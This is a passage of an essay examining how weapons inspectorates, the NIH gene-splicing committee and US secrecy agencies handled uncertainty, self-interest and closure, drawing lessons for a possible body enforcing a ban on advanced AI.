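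No search can reduce such a doubt to zero. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a country has a hidden stockpile, and that inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding it if it exists. After four months without a find, the probability that there is a stockpile falls to 40 per cent. After two years it is 7 per cent. Inspectors can estimate how fast the probability is falling, but somebody else has to decide when it is low enough.

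A panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim told the Security Council much the same in March 1999. It concluded that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone, that complete verification might be unattainable, and that the acceptable level of uncertainty was a matter of policy. UNSCOM had withdrawn its inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them return. UNSCOM lost much of its remaining support because of reports that American intelligence had used it to spy on the Iraqi leadership.

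### What the inspectors said in early 2003

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments, which was meant to make them more independent. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat and former head of the IAEA, led the new commission. Iraq let inspectors in again in November 2002, under the threat of an American invasion, and they made 731 inspections at 411 sites before leaving the following March.

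In his report to the Council on 27 January 2003, Blix said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and he listed the missing bombs and other gaps in its accounts. On 14 February he reported that inspectors had found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. Some items were still unaccounted for, and he warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not rule it out. On 7 March he estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years. Iraq had by then begun to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which could fly further than 150 kilometres. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the same day that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

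Supporters of an invasion saw the request for more time as endless delay. More time did suit UNMOVIC, since a finding that Iraq was hiding weapons would probably have led to war and ended the inspections, and a finding that it had none would have ended the search. An agency that cared only about its own survival would have reported, as Blix did, that the matter was still open.

But that was also the correct account of the evidence. A finding that Iraq had disarmed also threatened UNMOVIC less than this suggests, because the Security Council had already decided that monitoring would continue after disarmament. Blix gave a time limit, which an official seeking permanent employment would have avoided. His reports were also less alarming than the claims of the American and British governments, two of the most powerful members of the Council that sponsored him.

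### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion in March 2003, the United States sent its own team, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. It had more than a thousand people, control of the territory, and captured officials to question. David Kay, its first leader, had expected to find stockpiles. In January 2004, after resigning, he told a Senate committee that "we were almost all wrong".

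His successor, Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, published the main report that autumn. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, as it had claimed, and had ended its nuclear programme the same year. It found no sign that Iraq had resumed production in either field. Saddam hoped to rebuild some of these programmes once sanctions ended, and he had let the doubts that inspectors were trying to resolve persist, partly to deter Iran.

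Even this did not prove that nothing remained. A 2014 New York Times investigation reported that American troops came across roughly 5,000 old chemical shells, bombs and warheads in Iraq from 2004 to 2011, all made before 1991 and many of them corroded. If inspections could end only when Iraq contained no chemical weapons at all, Iraq would have failed that test for years after its weapons programme had ended.

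Inspectors in Iraq and Syria kept saying that the countries' accounts of their weapons did not add up, and they were right about the accounts each time. Yet suspicion of Iraq continued for more than a decade after its stockpile was gone, while Syria still had hidden weapons about as long after the verified destruction of those it had declared. A sponsor therefore cannot tell from an inspectorate's persistent doubts whether the inspectorate is protecting itself, or even whether anything is hidden.

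### Four more years in New York

UNMOVIC stayed open for more than four years after its inspectors left Iraq, and for nearly three after Duelfer's report. Blix retired in mid-2003 and his deputy, Demetrius Perricos, took over. The remaining staff studied satellite images of Iraqi sites, traced missile engines to scrapyards abroad, trained a reserve of inspectors and wrote a history of more than a thousand pages on the Iraqi programmes. Some of this work was useful, but none of it required an inspection commission for Iraq.

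The delay came mainly from the Council. In May 2003 it promised to revisit UNMOVIC's mandate, but its members disagreed about how to end the inspections. The United States and Britain relied on the Iraq Survey Group and would not let the UN inspectors back in. Russia wanted the UN inspectors to confirm that Iraq had disarmed before the Council dismissed them. Some governments also hoped to turn UNMOVIC into a permanent body for biological weapons and missiles, which had no inspectorate.

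They faced no financial pressure either. The oil sales that funded UNMOVIC had stopped in 2003, but the money left in the account could cover its costs of about $10 million a year. Iraq's new government wanted that money back and asked the Council to close the commission, but Iraq had no vote on the Council. Fees from importers had similarly kept the American tea board going.

The staff seem to have done little to prolong this. In June 2007 Perricos told The Washington Post that the situation was unhealthy, and pointed out that the Council controlled the money. An agency head defending his agency's existence would be unlikely to call its situation unhealthy, though Perricos stopped short of asking for closure. On 29 June the Council voted 14 to 0 to end the mandate and return the unspent funds to Iraq. Russia abstained, objecting that the resolution left open whether Iraq had been free of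 banned weapons.

### Who can end an inspectorate

Closing UNMOVIC required nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The legal scholar David Caron had described this problem in 1993 as the "reverse veto". When a Council decision has no end date, a permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing any resolution to end it. By contrast, the mandate of the joint team that investigated chemical attacks in Syria expired unless the Council renewed it, so Russia closed the team with a veto while it still had attacks to examine.

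| Body | If its members do nothing | Who can block a change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | It continues | Any member, by voting against a treaty amendment | Still open |
| UNMOVIC | It continued | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Closed in 2007, after its task had ended |
| UN–OPCW team on Syria | It expired | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Closed in 2017, with its task unfinished |

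Formally, the OPCW is the hardest of the three to close. Amending the Chemical Weapons Convention takes a majority of all members with none voting against, so each of the 193 members has a veto. The members of an AI treaty could copy this rule, since MIRI's draft already borrows from the convention. A single government could then keep the inspectorate open after every other member thought the danger had passed.

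One large member can still bring the OPCW's work close to a halt. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to dismiss the first director-general, José Bustani, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the convention, and won the vote by 48 to 7 with 43 abstentions. In 2026 it did not pay its dues, and the experts' letter that Erath reprints put the debt at $17 million, about a fifth of a yearly budget that the United States had voted for. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November that a quarter of the budget was missing. She told her staff that operations would pause in December, and the destruction of Syria's newly found weapons was among the activities at risk.

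## The committee that loosened the rules on gene splicing

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which advised the US government on the safety of gene splicing, helped write strict rules in 1976 and had relaxed most of them by 1982. Researchers could test the danger in a laboratory, so the committee had an easier question than the UN inspectors, who could never prove that Iraq had no hidden weapons. Critics worried that the committee would be too lenient because scientists dominated it and the agency that ran it also paid for much of the research.

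### From a moratorium to strict rules

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different sources. For example, they can cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA, insert a frog gene, and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the new gene each time it divides. Bacteria altered this way can sometimes make useful proteins, such as insulin.

By 1973 some of these researchers feared that they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. The National Academy of Sciences formed a group under Paul Berg of Stanford University, and in July 1974 the group asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to create an advisory committee, which the NIH did that October. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference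 centre in California. They recommended going ahead with most experiments, with precautions that matched the estimated risk.

NIH turned this advice into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, while in a P4 laboratory scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, which could not tolerate sunlight and needed nutrients scarce outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited some experiments altogether.

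At first the rules bound only researchers with NIH money. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none.

### Why the first revision took so long

NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revising within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most of the experiments, was unlikely to cause an epidemic. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the guidelines, and they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

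The committee began a new draft in January 1977. That June, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH then held a public hearing, consulted specialists on viruses and plant diseases, and mailed a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people. The health department held another hearing before the new rules took effect in January 1979.

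In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA experiments. Another lawsuit tried to block a study by the NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, who wanted to put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and see whether the bacteria could infect mice. In March 1978 a judge let the study proceed. In results published the next year, mice fed or injected with live bacteria carrying the viral DNA in the small loops called plasmids did not become infected.

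The dates support Fredrickson's claim that outsiders caused the delay, although he had a motive to blame them. The committee started revising the guidelines only seven months after they appeared. Rules can therefore outlast the evidence for them even when the people in charge want to relax them. Fredrickson later wrote in his memoir that the restrictions had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, estimates in the memoir's foreword that Asilomar and the committee together set the research back by two or three years at most.

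### How most experiments became exempt

Under the 1978 revision, anyone could propose a change to the rules. NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, where members would debate it in public and vote. NIH made the final decision. Fredrickson noted that this procedure could even eliminate the rules "when the need passes". According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the revision also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. NIH then amended the rules about every three months.

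| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and no rules for the least risky |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments, and less reporting to NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more types of host cell, and further cuts in reporting |
| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

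*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that about 80 per cent of studies used K-12, so the 1981 exemption probably covered most of the field. Universities had set up local biosafety committees to supervise the work, and representatives of those committees requested the exemption.

In April 1981 two scientists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing all penalties. Baltimore had been among the first to call for caution, signing both the 1974 letter and the Asilomar statement. A working group of the committee disagreed with the proposal. Its chair, Susan Gottesman, drafted an alternative that simplified the rules but kept them compulsory, and the committee approved it in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3.

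Part of the case for relaxing the rules was the safety record. By 1983, Talbot wrote, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones over ten years, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. If each laboratory had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an outbreak, the chance of getting through 1,000 laboratory-years without one would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A record like this is strong evidence against a danger that people would notice. It is weaker evidence about slow or hidden harm, and no evidence about experiments that nobody was allowed to do. NIH also started a formal programme of risk-assessment experiments in 1979.

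### A committee with an interest in leniency

Members of the recombinant DNA committee had the opposite incentive to officials whose jobs depend on a ban. The original 14 were all scientists, and looser rules would help them or their colleagues. They were part-time advisers, so they had little to lose if the committee closed. NIH wanted to fund discoveries, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how NIH worked with EMBO, a European biology organisation, to get the American rules relaxed. Advice to loosen the rules therefore did not go against the advisers' own interests, and on its own it should have carried less weight than the Civil Aeronautics Board's support for deregulation.

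But Congress and the public could check what the committee said, because it met in public and NIH published thousands of pages of documents. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents to judge whether Harvard and MIT should do the riskier experiments. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. It did not consider the later exemptions, but its recommendation showed that people outside the field could accept the basic approach.

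NIH also broadened the committee, adding a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. At the end of 1978 the committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. The 1982 vote to keep the rules compulsory suggests that the members did not simply want as little regulation as possible. They may still have been protecting research, since Fredrickson and Ray Thornton, the former congressman who chaired the committee, thought the committee's survival would reassure the public and policymakers.

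In *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (2020), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Edward Hammond argues that NIH could not police researchers it had funded for decades. He says that punishing them would also reflect badly on its decisions to fund them, and that it filled its oversight committees with people who depended on its grants. According to Hammond, in more than 40 years NIH never withdrew an institution's recombinant DNA funding for breaking the guidelines, even when local committees had not met for years. He cites 128 containment breaches that laboratories reported between 2004 and 2017, and suspects there were others, since NIH had never punished anyone for failing to report an accident.

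NIH did punish at least one researcher. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission. Fredrickson imposed penalties that affected his existing grants and limited his access to new ones for three years. Cline's case was unusually flagrant, so it does not rebut Hammond's complaint about routine enforcement. Hammond's figures cover breaches of containment, not outbreaks, and do not show that the exemptions of the early 1980s were a mistake. His evidence better supports moving enforcement to an independent agency. Even Walters, who thought the arrangement had worked reasonably well, saw good theoretical reasons to separate oversight from funding.

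An AI enforcement body could have the same bias towards leniency if its experts hoped to build more powerful systems and it was run by a ministry that promotes the AI industry.

### A new task in gene therapy

By 1982 the committee's work was "winding down", according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. That November a presidential commission on bioethics published *Splicing Life*, a report on changing human genes. One option it listed was to adapt the committee to oversee experiments that put new genes into patients. Fredrickson had already proposed a broader committee with less routine paperwork. Members accepted the new role in stages over the next two years.

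This was goal succession, but the members had not invented the task to save the committee. Cline's experiments had shown that doctors might try gene therapy before anyone had agreed on rules for it. The committee approved its first study in patients in 1988, according to a timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). The first authorised attempt at treatment followed in 1990.

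The new task overlapped with the work of the FDA, which had decided in 1984 to regulate gene therapy products. In 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed closing the committee. The proposal, repeated in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), would have left approval of gene therapy experiments to the FDA, which already had the legal authority. A parent agency trying to maximize its power would not have proposed this. The American Society for Microbiology and others outside NIH objected. One argument for keeping the committee was that it reviewed experiments in public, while the FDA reviewed them in private. NIH kept the committee as an advisory body but gave up its own power to approve the experiments.

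In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager in relatively good health, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The next year NIH required the committee to review experiments before local boards did, which gave its advice more influence. A visible failure affected the committee's future more than years of routine work had, as with the federal agencies that Carpenter and Lewis studied.

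### The end of case reviews

In 2013 NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory organisation, whether the committee still needed to review individual gene therapy studies. The institute's panel, chaired by health law professor Lawrence Gostin, found that existing regulation could handle most studies and advised limiting the committee's reviews to truly novel ones (Finch and Gostin, 2026, *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*).

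NIH largely followed this advice in 2016. Local boards could now ask for a national review if a study carried an unknown risk, relied on animal or laboratory tests of unknown value, or delivered genes in a way whose toxic effects were poorly understood. NIH's director could also request one. After that, only about 1 per cent of studies went to the committee. In August 2018 NIH proposed ending the reviews, and it did so in April 2019.

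Hammond objects that this left many kinds of risky experiments to local committees made up mostly of the researchers' colleagues, with no national body a worried member could appeal to. Many commenters on the proposal, including Gelsinger's father, wanted to keep the reviews. The FDA still reviewed gene therapy trials, but it did not replace the committee as a public forum or as an adviser on laboratory safety.

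The successor, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, first met in December 2019. It advised NIH on the safety, ethics and social effects of emerging biotechnologies, such as gene drives, which spread a chosen trait through a wild population. It did not approve or reject experiments. Its charter, printed in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*, put its annual cost at about $421,000, including less than one full-time post, so NIH officials had very little budget or staff to protect.

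In May 2025 members of the successor committee learned that the Trump administration was closing it to improve efficiency, and they met for the last time that September. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* lists the committee among 75 health advisory committees closed that year. The list dates it to 1974, treating the two committees as one body that changed its name and duties.

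The guidelines lasted longer than the committee that wrote them. In August 2026, half a century after Asilomar, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would also cover natural disease-causing microbes and toxins, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. The new policy would put less emphasis on whether an experiment involved recombinant DNA.

### Why superintelligence would be harder to test

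The committee could relax its rules in steps because the 1976 guidelines allowed most experiments under containment. Each year's work produced more evidence about the danger, and researchers could test a particular fear, such as whether the K-12 strain would spread a virus, with a few mice. Most laboratories used K-12, so the results applied to much of the field.

Advocates of an AI ban deny that anyone could test superintelligence this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think its builders would have to succeed on the first attempt. In their view, experiments on weaker systems cannot settle how a much more capable one would behave, and a failed test of the more capable system could kill everyone. The MIRI draft treaty would still let researchers study existing models and train small ones, so some evidence about alignment would accumulate. But the systems the ban exists to prevent would have no safety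 record, however long the ban lasted. An enforcement body that wanted to relax the ban would have to rely much more on theory and on results from weaker models than the recombinant DNA committee did.

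## Secrecy and outside review: atomic energy and cryptography

Outsiders could check the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's reasoning because the committee met in public and its evidence was open. Checking an agency that relies on classification, which legally restricts information to people with a security clearance, is much harder. The US Atomic Energy Commission and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, both tried to impose secrecy on people who did not work for them.

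### Secrecy as a form of regulation

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, argued that every bureaucracy tries to keep its knowledge and intentions secret because this shields it from criticism. Harper's reprinted the passage in *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009). Weber added that officials instinctively resist when a parliament tries to gather expert knowledge by its own means, such as a committee of inquiry, since a badly informed parliament has little power over them.

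The US Congress set up an inquiry into government secrecy in 1994, under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) describes secrecy as a form of government regulation. The US government has had to publish ordinary regulations since the 1930s, but people cannot find out how many limits secrecy places on what they may know. In *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997), the chairman told the Senate that the citizen "does not even know that he or she is being regulated".

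The commission found that agencies had few incentives to release old secrets. More than 1.5 billion pages of government records over 25 years old were still classified, and officials made about 3.6 million new classification decisions in 1995. The commission expected the system to perpetuate itself unless outsiders intervened. It therefore proposed a law under which classification would lapse after ten years unless the agency certified that the information still needed protection. Congress never passed the law. In later testimony posted on Unredacted, the blog of a research group that campaigns for open records, a witness said that most of the commission's other recommendations had produced no results either.

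The commission's *Chairman's Foreword* quotes Senator John Kerry, whose committee had read thousands of classified documents about missing American soldiers. He thought at most a couple of hundred pages still mattered for security, and officials had more often used classification "to hide negative political information, not secrets".

Weber's theory fits the agencies of the 1990s better than it fits their sponsors. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review of a book by Moynihan in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the executive branch began most of the decade's efforts to reduce secrecy and that Congress opposed many of them. In 1997 majorities in both houses voted against revealing even the total intelligence budget. The same magazine's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997) reports that the government was by then declassifying records faster than ever, although many agencies openly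 defied the new requirements. A president could evidently overrule agencies that wanted to keep their secrets, but a legislature might not help.

### What secrecy would hide under an AI ban

Suppose an AI inspectorate refuses 100 research licences in a year because the experiments might reveal dangerous training methods, and 60 of those refusals are mistakes. If it publishes the proposals and its reasons, other scientists can dispute them, and the legislature can learn that 60 of the refusals were wrong. If it classifies them, the legislature knows only that inspectors stopped 100 experiments, and may assume that all of them were dangerous. The rejected applicants cannot explain the mistakes, because they have not seen the secret findings the inspectors relied on.

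Secrecy would also make it harder to notice when the reasons for the ban had weakened. If a classified study found that a method of controlling AI systems did not work, outside researchers could not repeat the study with better tools ten years later. The inspectorate might keep citing the result long after it stopped being true.

Officials can keep too much secret without lying or even thinking about their own jobs. They may share the blame for a disaster if they release a dangerous document, but they will rarely hear a complaint if they keep a harmless one secret. Excessive secrecy is therefore weak evidence of self-interest. Officials' written reasons for wanting something kept secret are better evidence.

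### Atomic information that was secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of American nuclear technology to a commission of five civilians. It also created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided it could safely publish. If a physicist worked out a new weapon design at home, without government money or documents, the design would therefore have been secret from the start, or "born secret", as lawyers call it.

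Atomic information stays secret until an official decides to release it, whereas most other information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Doing nothing therefore keeps the atomic restrictions in force, as it did in the UN Security Council's decisions on Iraq. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors and let cleared companies see some restricted data, but it kept the same default.

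The commission did make many secrets public. At UN conferences in Geneva in 1955 and 1958, it released a large amount of reactor research and then almost all its work on controlled nuclear fusion. It wanted a nuclear power industry to develop, and companies could not build reactors without the information, so its interest in its own mission favoured openness here.

The Atomic Energy Commission's interests were different when it came to medical records. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the wartime atomic bomb project and then the commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retained it, apparently without telling most of them what it was. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote to the commission's office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that it should withhold and classify as secret any documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public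 opinion or result in legal suits".

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Bill Clinton appointed in 1994, discussed the memo in its 1995 final report. It concluded that officials had kept such records secret to avoid embarrassment and legal liability as well as to protect national security. The memo is unusually good evidence because it gives the motive directly, and that motive is unrelated to national security. The secrecy lasted a long time. The journalist Eileen Welsome first identified several of the patients in 1993, when it was too late for most of them or their doctors to answer questions.

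Most of the commission's secrets concerned weapons, so one memo does not show that it used secrecy mainly to protect itself. But it used the same classification system for both purposes, and someone without a clearance could not tell why it had withheld a particular document. An AI inspectorate might likewise classify a dangerous algorithm for good reason and then use the same rules to hide an accident in its own testing laboratory.

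### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the courts had to decide whether the government could enforce the "born secret" rule against a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, factory tours and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy was preventing a proper debate about nuclear weapons. The Progressive, a small Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish his article and sent material from it to the Department of Energy, which had taken over the commission's secrets after Congress broke up the commission in 1974.

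The government sued, and Judge Robert Warren blocked publication that March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but reasoned that a mistake in the government's favour would only restrict the press, while a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Defenders of an AI ban reason the same way when they weigh the harm of delay against the risk of extinction.

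While the case was under appeal, a researcher helping the defence found reports with detailed weapons information on the open shelves of a government library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional.

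The case is weak evidence of self-interest, because officials had a plausible fear that the article would help other countries build hydrogen bombs. It does show that secrecy is hard to enforce against people who can work out the secret themselves. The government made matters worse by suing, because the lawsuit confirmed to readers that Morland's design was roughly right.

### The NSA and academic cryptographers

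The NSA has a conflict of interest over encryption. Strong codes protect American banks and companies, but they make it harder for the agency to read other people's messages. This mattered little until the 1970s, because hardly anyone outside governments did serious research on codes. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. British government cryptographers had found much the same method a few years earlier, but their employer did not reveal it until 1997.

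In 1978 the NSA had the patent office issue secrecy orders on two private inventions, an encryption device by the computer scientist George Davida and a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners. The orders barred the inventors from discussing their work, under threat of prison. Davida and Nicolai went to the press, and the government lifted the orders within months. These mistakes became public only because the inventors complained, so nobody knows how many others quietly obeyed unjustified orders.

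The government also controlled exports of encryption as if it were a weapon. In the early and mid-1990s, companies could usually export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A 56-bit key, the length in the government's own standard for civilian use, has 65,536 times as many.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, it could have searched the same share of possible 40-bit keys in about three seconds. So anyone could see that the encryption the government allowed companies to export was weak, regardless of what officials said.

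Officials had often said that critics would support the controls if they could see the secret evidence. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to examine this. Thirteen of the 16 members of its committee got security clearances and attended classified briefings. The committee's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, concluded that the country could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified material, because secret details mattered in particular operations but were not essential for understanding the broad choices. The report recommended relaxing the export controls gradually.

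The government moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department in 1996. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length after a technical review. By then software companies had lobbied hard against the controls, and foreign competitors were selling strong encryption. A federal appeals court had also ruled that the controls violated free speech, though it later withdrew that ruling in order to rehear the case. The NSA neither led nor prevented the loosening of the controls.

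### The pause in cryptography research in 2026

AI has revived the dispute. In the summer of 2026, researchers at Anthropic used an AI model to find attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. They published both attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) how outsiders could check them. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it works. Assessing the AES attack takes more expert judgement, even with a computer-checked proof.

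While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

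The statement does not mention a pause. But two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to stop their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, adds that Google has paused too and that the NSA may want stricter rules. Under such rules, AI company staff might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant finding first. One of the story's sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research. Morland's article similarly became an official secret, although he had never seen a classified document.

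The NSA's influence may extend beyond cryptography. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He says the administration's reasons for hiding this oversight are not entirely clear. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", which is close to the Moynihan Commission's description of secrecy, but he approves of it as smart and proactive.

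Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms, so independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the threat is. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, a joint notice by the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They could both be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Without those details, rumours spread, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks many were unfounded, including claims that AI had already "cracked" encryption.

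The NSA's motives are open to obvious suspicion, because an agency that breaks codes would benefit from hearing about new weaknesses before anyone can fix them. But on 2 December it also urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that are designed to resist quantum computers and do not share these weaknesses. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. It counts as advice against the NSA's own interest, because an agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have done better to say nothing.

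Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should disclose a dangerous flaw carefully, so that people have time to fix it, but she opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). People trust modern encryption because independent experts have spent decades trying to break it, and she sees no reason to assume that new mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but readers can assess her argument without taking her word for it.

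The AI companies have mixed interests as well. Their joint statement cites Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, and they want to keep working. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The NSA has not publicly confirmed the pause or explained what would end it, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is lasting too long.

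### When secrecy is justified

Some findings are dangerous to publish. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the government's 56-bit standard, and its engineers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The NSA already knew of it. IBM strengthened its design against the attack and, after discussions with the agency, kept the reason secret. Outsiders noticed unexplained features in the cipher and suspected the NSA had sabotaged it.

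Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and found that the cipher resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed the story in 1994. Secrecy had protected weaker ciphers from the attack for more than a decade, but it had also prevented honest officials from showing that they were honest. The critics were right, however, that the NSA had favoured the short key that made the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine possible.

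Even the Moynihan Commission's vice chairman, Representative Larry Combest, strongly defended secrecy. In his *Vice Chairman's Foreword*, he warned that hastily releasing old files in bulk could expose informants and intelligence methods. He thought the government's moral duty to protect informants was at least as strong as the case for openness. An AI inspectorate that relied on whistleblowers would have the same duty to them.

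A ban on general AI would also produce technical secrets. Suppose inspectors raid a covert project and find an algorithm that cuts the computation needed for a given model by a factor of 100. A model that took 10^24 operations would then take 10^22, the level below which MIRI's draft treaty requires no approval. If the inspectors published the algorithm, anyone with a modest number of chips could use it. Users of a broken cipher can switch to a better one, but there is no similar fix once people know how to build dangerous AI with less computation. Goldwasser's case for open research is therefore weaker here, although her warning that others will make the same discovery still applies.

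Evidence that the ban could safely end might also be dangerous to publish. For example, a proven method of controlling superintelligence might reveal a good deal about how to build it. The inspectorate could then have a defensible reason to keep secret the best argument for its own closure.

But much of what a sponsor needs to know would not help someone build a forbidden system. The inspectorate could publish how many licences it refused, how often a review overturned its decisions, and how long it kept each finding secret. If the National Research Council's conclusion about encryption also holds for AI, legislators could use such information to debate the main lines of the policy.

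### Reviewers with clearances

When evidence must stay secret, a sponsor could give outside experts clearances to check it. The government tried this in 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police obtain the keys. The chip used a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack, and five outside cryptographers were allowed to examine it. They reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut to break it.

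The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T who had no access to the secret design, tested a device that used the same system. He found that users could keep the encryption but disable the part that gave police access, which the five reviewers had not yet examined. In 1998 the NSA published Skipjack, and within months outside cryptographers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. The attack did not break the full cipher, so the panel had answered its question correctly. But a brief review of one component by five people could not replace examination of the whole system by any cryptographer who wanted to study it.

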